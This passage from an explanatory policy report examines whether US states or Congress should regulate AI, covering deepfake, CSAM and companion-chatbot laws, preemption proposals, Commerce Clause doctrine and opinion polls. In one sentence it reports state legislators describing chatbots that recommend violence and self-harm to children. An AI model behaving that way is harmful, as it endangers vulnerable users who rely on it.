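Removal deadlines are a closer test because they bind companies. Texas gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, according to MultiState, while Florida and the TAKE IT DOWN Act allow 48 hours. A platform that removes the deepfake within 48 hours meets all three deadlines, though it may still need to handle different kinds of requests.

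State approaches conflict most clearly on tools that make sexual images. Texas House Bill 581 requires public tools for creating artificial sexual material to check users' ages, and it allows an app to use only the face and body of a consenting adult. Minnesota bans nudification even if the adult consents. California's Assembly Bill 621 instead penalizes companies that knowingly or recklessly help a deepfake pornography service stay in business.

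A company could therefore follow Texas law and break Minnesota's. It could obey both by turning the feature off in Minnesota, which would be a real burden for a company offering a general image generator, but a modest one compared with retraining its model.

State chatbot laws vary more than state CSAM laws. Brennen counted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most built on the 2025 laws in California and New York. Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental supervision, while California's 2025 law does not require companies to verify ages. A national chatbot company therefore has a better argument for one standard than an image company has against CSAM laws.

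### The arguments for state authority

Congress has been slow to regulate AI. The Common Sense Institute, which opposed Colorado's law, noted that members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills between January 2023 and January 2025 and passed none. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite figures showing that 22 states passed laws against AI-generated CSAM or other nonconsensual sexual images in 2024. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act the next year. Victims in those states would have waited longer for protection if states had left the subject to Congress.

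States can also learn from one another's mistakes. Colorado's broad law on algorithmic discrimination did not spread. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas legislators greatly narrowed theirs. Chatbot laws have spread quickly, which shows that states copy ideas they like but not that the laws work. Few have been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effects on children.

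Child protection and criminal law are traditional state responsibilities, and state and local prosecutors handle the great majority of American criminal cases. A school deepfake case usually starts with a local principal, parent or police officer. There is no national count of how many deepfake cases state and federal prosecutors each bring, so the argument for state authority relies on how law enforcement is divided in general.

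On June 16, 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress in a letter to reject the three-year override in the Great American AI Act draft. Senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026). StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that the advocacy group ARI assembled the letter and that 51 of the signers had also signed its 2025 letter against the moratorium.

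In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the legislators called states "laboratories of democracy" and described parents struggling to protect children from chatbots that recommend violence and self-harm. They predicted that companies would use the override in court against laws it was not meant to cover. That fear was reasonable given Bullock's reading of the draft, even though most deepfake laws would have survived.

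The legislators also wrote that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. This criticism was largely right about training data and child safety, but wrong about catastrophic risk, where the draft contained federal duties.

The letter shows bipartisan concern, but not what most state legislators think. It had 203 signers, 28 of them from Vermont, and the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. The 2025 letter had broader support. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* lists 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent from all 50 states.

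Many state attorneys general want Congress to regulate AI. On September 24, 2026, those of 23 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" (Lund, 2026, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*). In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general pressed Congress to protect children online (NAAG, *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*). These requests are consistent with the November 2025 letter against a moratorium, because a federal law can add protections without removing state ones.

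State authority also has a drawback for victims, because a teenager whose classmates make fake nudes of her has different remedies in different states. Sponsors of a federal framework wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." This is a good argument for a national minimum, but it is no reason to stop a state from offering more.

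### The Dormant Commerce Clause

Some opponents of state AI laws think the dormant Commerce Clause, the implied limit on state burdens on interstate trade, already forbids the strictest ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited two articles on the subject in his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, one from Andreessen Horowitz and one by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on the limits of a state's power outside its borders.

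*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* made this argument harder to make. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever farmers raised them. Producers objected that almost all the cost fell on farms in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a rule that would make a state law almost automatically invalid just because it changes how people do business in other states.

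The producers lost, but the ruling left AI companies some room to challenge state laws. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts may weigh a law's burden on trade against its local benefits. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Justice Barrett, voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh financial costs against moral benefits.

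Under the dormant Commerce Clause, an AI developer's strongest challenge would be to a state rule on training, since it could argue that one state was in effect controlling a model used in all 50. The argument is weaker against a nudification ban, because a company can disable the feature for users in that state and the state has a strong interest in protecting children. It is weakest against laws on CSAM, which has no lawful interstate market to protect. The doctrine applies only where Congress has not legislated, so a federal statute could settle the question for either side.

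### Positions between the two

A federal floor, such as the one in the House version of the KIDS Act, answers the zip code objection but does little for a company that wants one set of rules. That is a small drawback for deepfake statutes, because the differences between them rarely affect what a company must do.

Congress could instead preempt state law only on listed subjects, as in the FRONTIER Act. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development, where companies build one expensive product for a national market. They thought states were better placed to regulate many specific uses of AI. That division would leave almost all laws on sexual deepfakes to the states.

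A third approach is to preempt state laws in exchange for strong federal rules. In the late 1980s, food companies feared that states would impose conflicting nutrition labels. Congress wrote a strict national standard that states could enforce but not change, and the companies accepted it. On vehicle emissions, Congress compromised between uniformity and state control. In 1967 it overrode state rules but allowed California to seek permission to set its own, so carmakers faced at most two standards.

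Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement. The Americans for Prosperity coalition wanted Congress to block state laws first and write the federal framework later. An expiry date on the block would limit the damage if Congress then failed to act, but states would still lose several years in which to respond to new products. Hayden preferred the approach in Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which he read as letting states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

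### What the polls asked

Each side has majority support in some polls, depending on the question. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, commissioned its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from Morning Consult. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption, ran polls with YouGov, reported in Toscano and Bailey's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) and the institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, worked with Echelon Insights on the poll reported in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025).

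| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | 1,022 voters | Whether to put a ten-year preemption of state AI regulation in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support for legislation "that would block states from regulating AI for ten years" | Opposed by about 3 to 1 |
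| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% to 29% for one policy |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | American voters | Support for a military spending provision "that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 57% opposed, 19% in favor, 24% unsure |

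TechNet asked people to choose between two options "even if neither is exactly right" and did not let them answer that they were unsure. It then presented statements, mostly in favor of a national standard, and asked again. Support for a national standard rose only to 75%, so most of that support existed before people heard the statements. But the question was about AI development and did not mention overriding existing state laws.

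The Institute for Family Studies asked about blocking state AI laws without mentioning any federal rule to replace them, which probably increased opposition. Its November question also mentioned a military spending bill, so some people may have objected to using that bill. Common Sense Media found that 70% of respondents thought Congress should not prohibit state regulation because doing so could weaken protections for children, but that reason was included in the question.

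These results conflict less than they seem to, since 73% of respondents in the Common Sense Media poll wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 70% in TechNet's agreed that national standards could still let states address their own residents' concerns. More recently, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more AI regulation, including 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, while 12% wanted less. The question did not distinguish between state and federal regulation.
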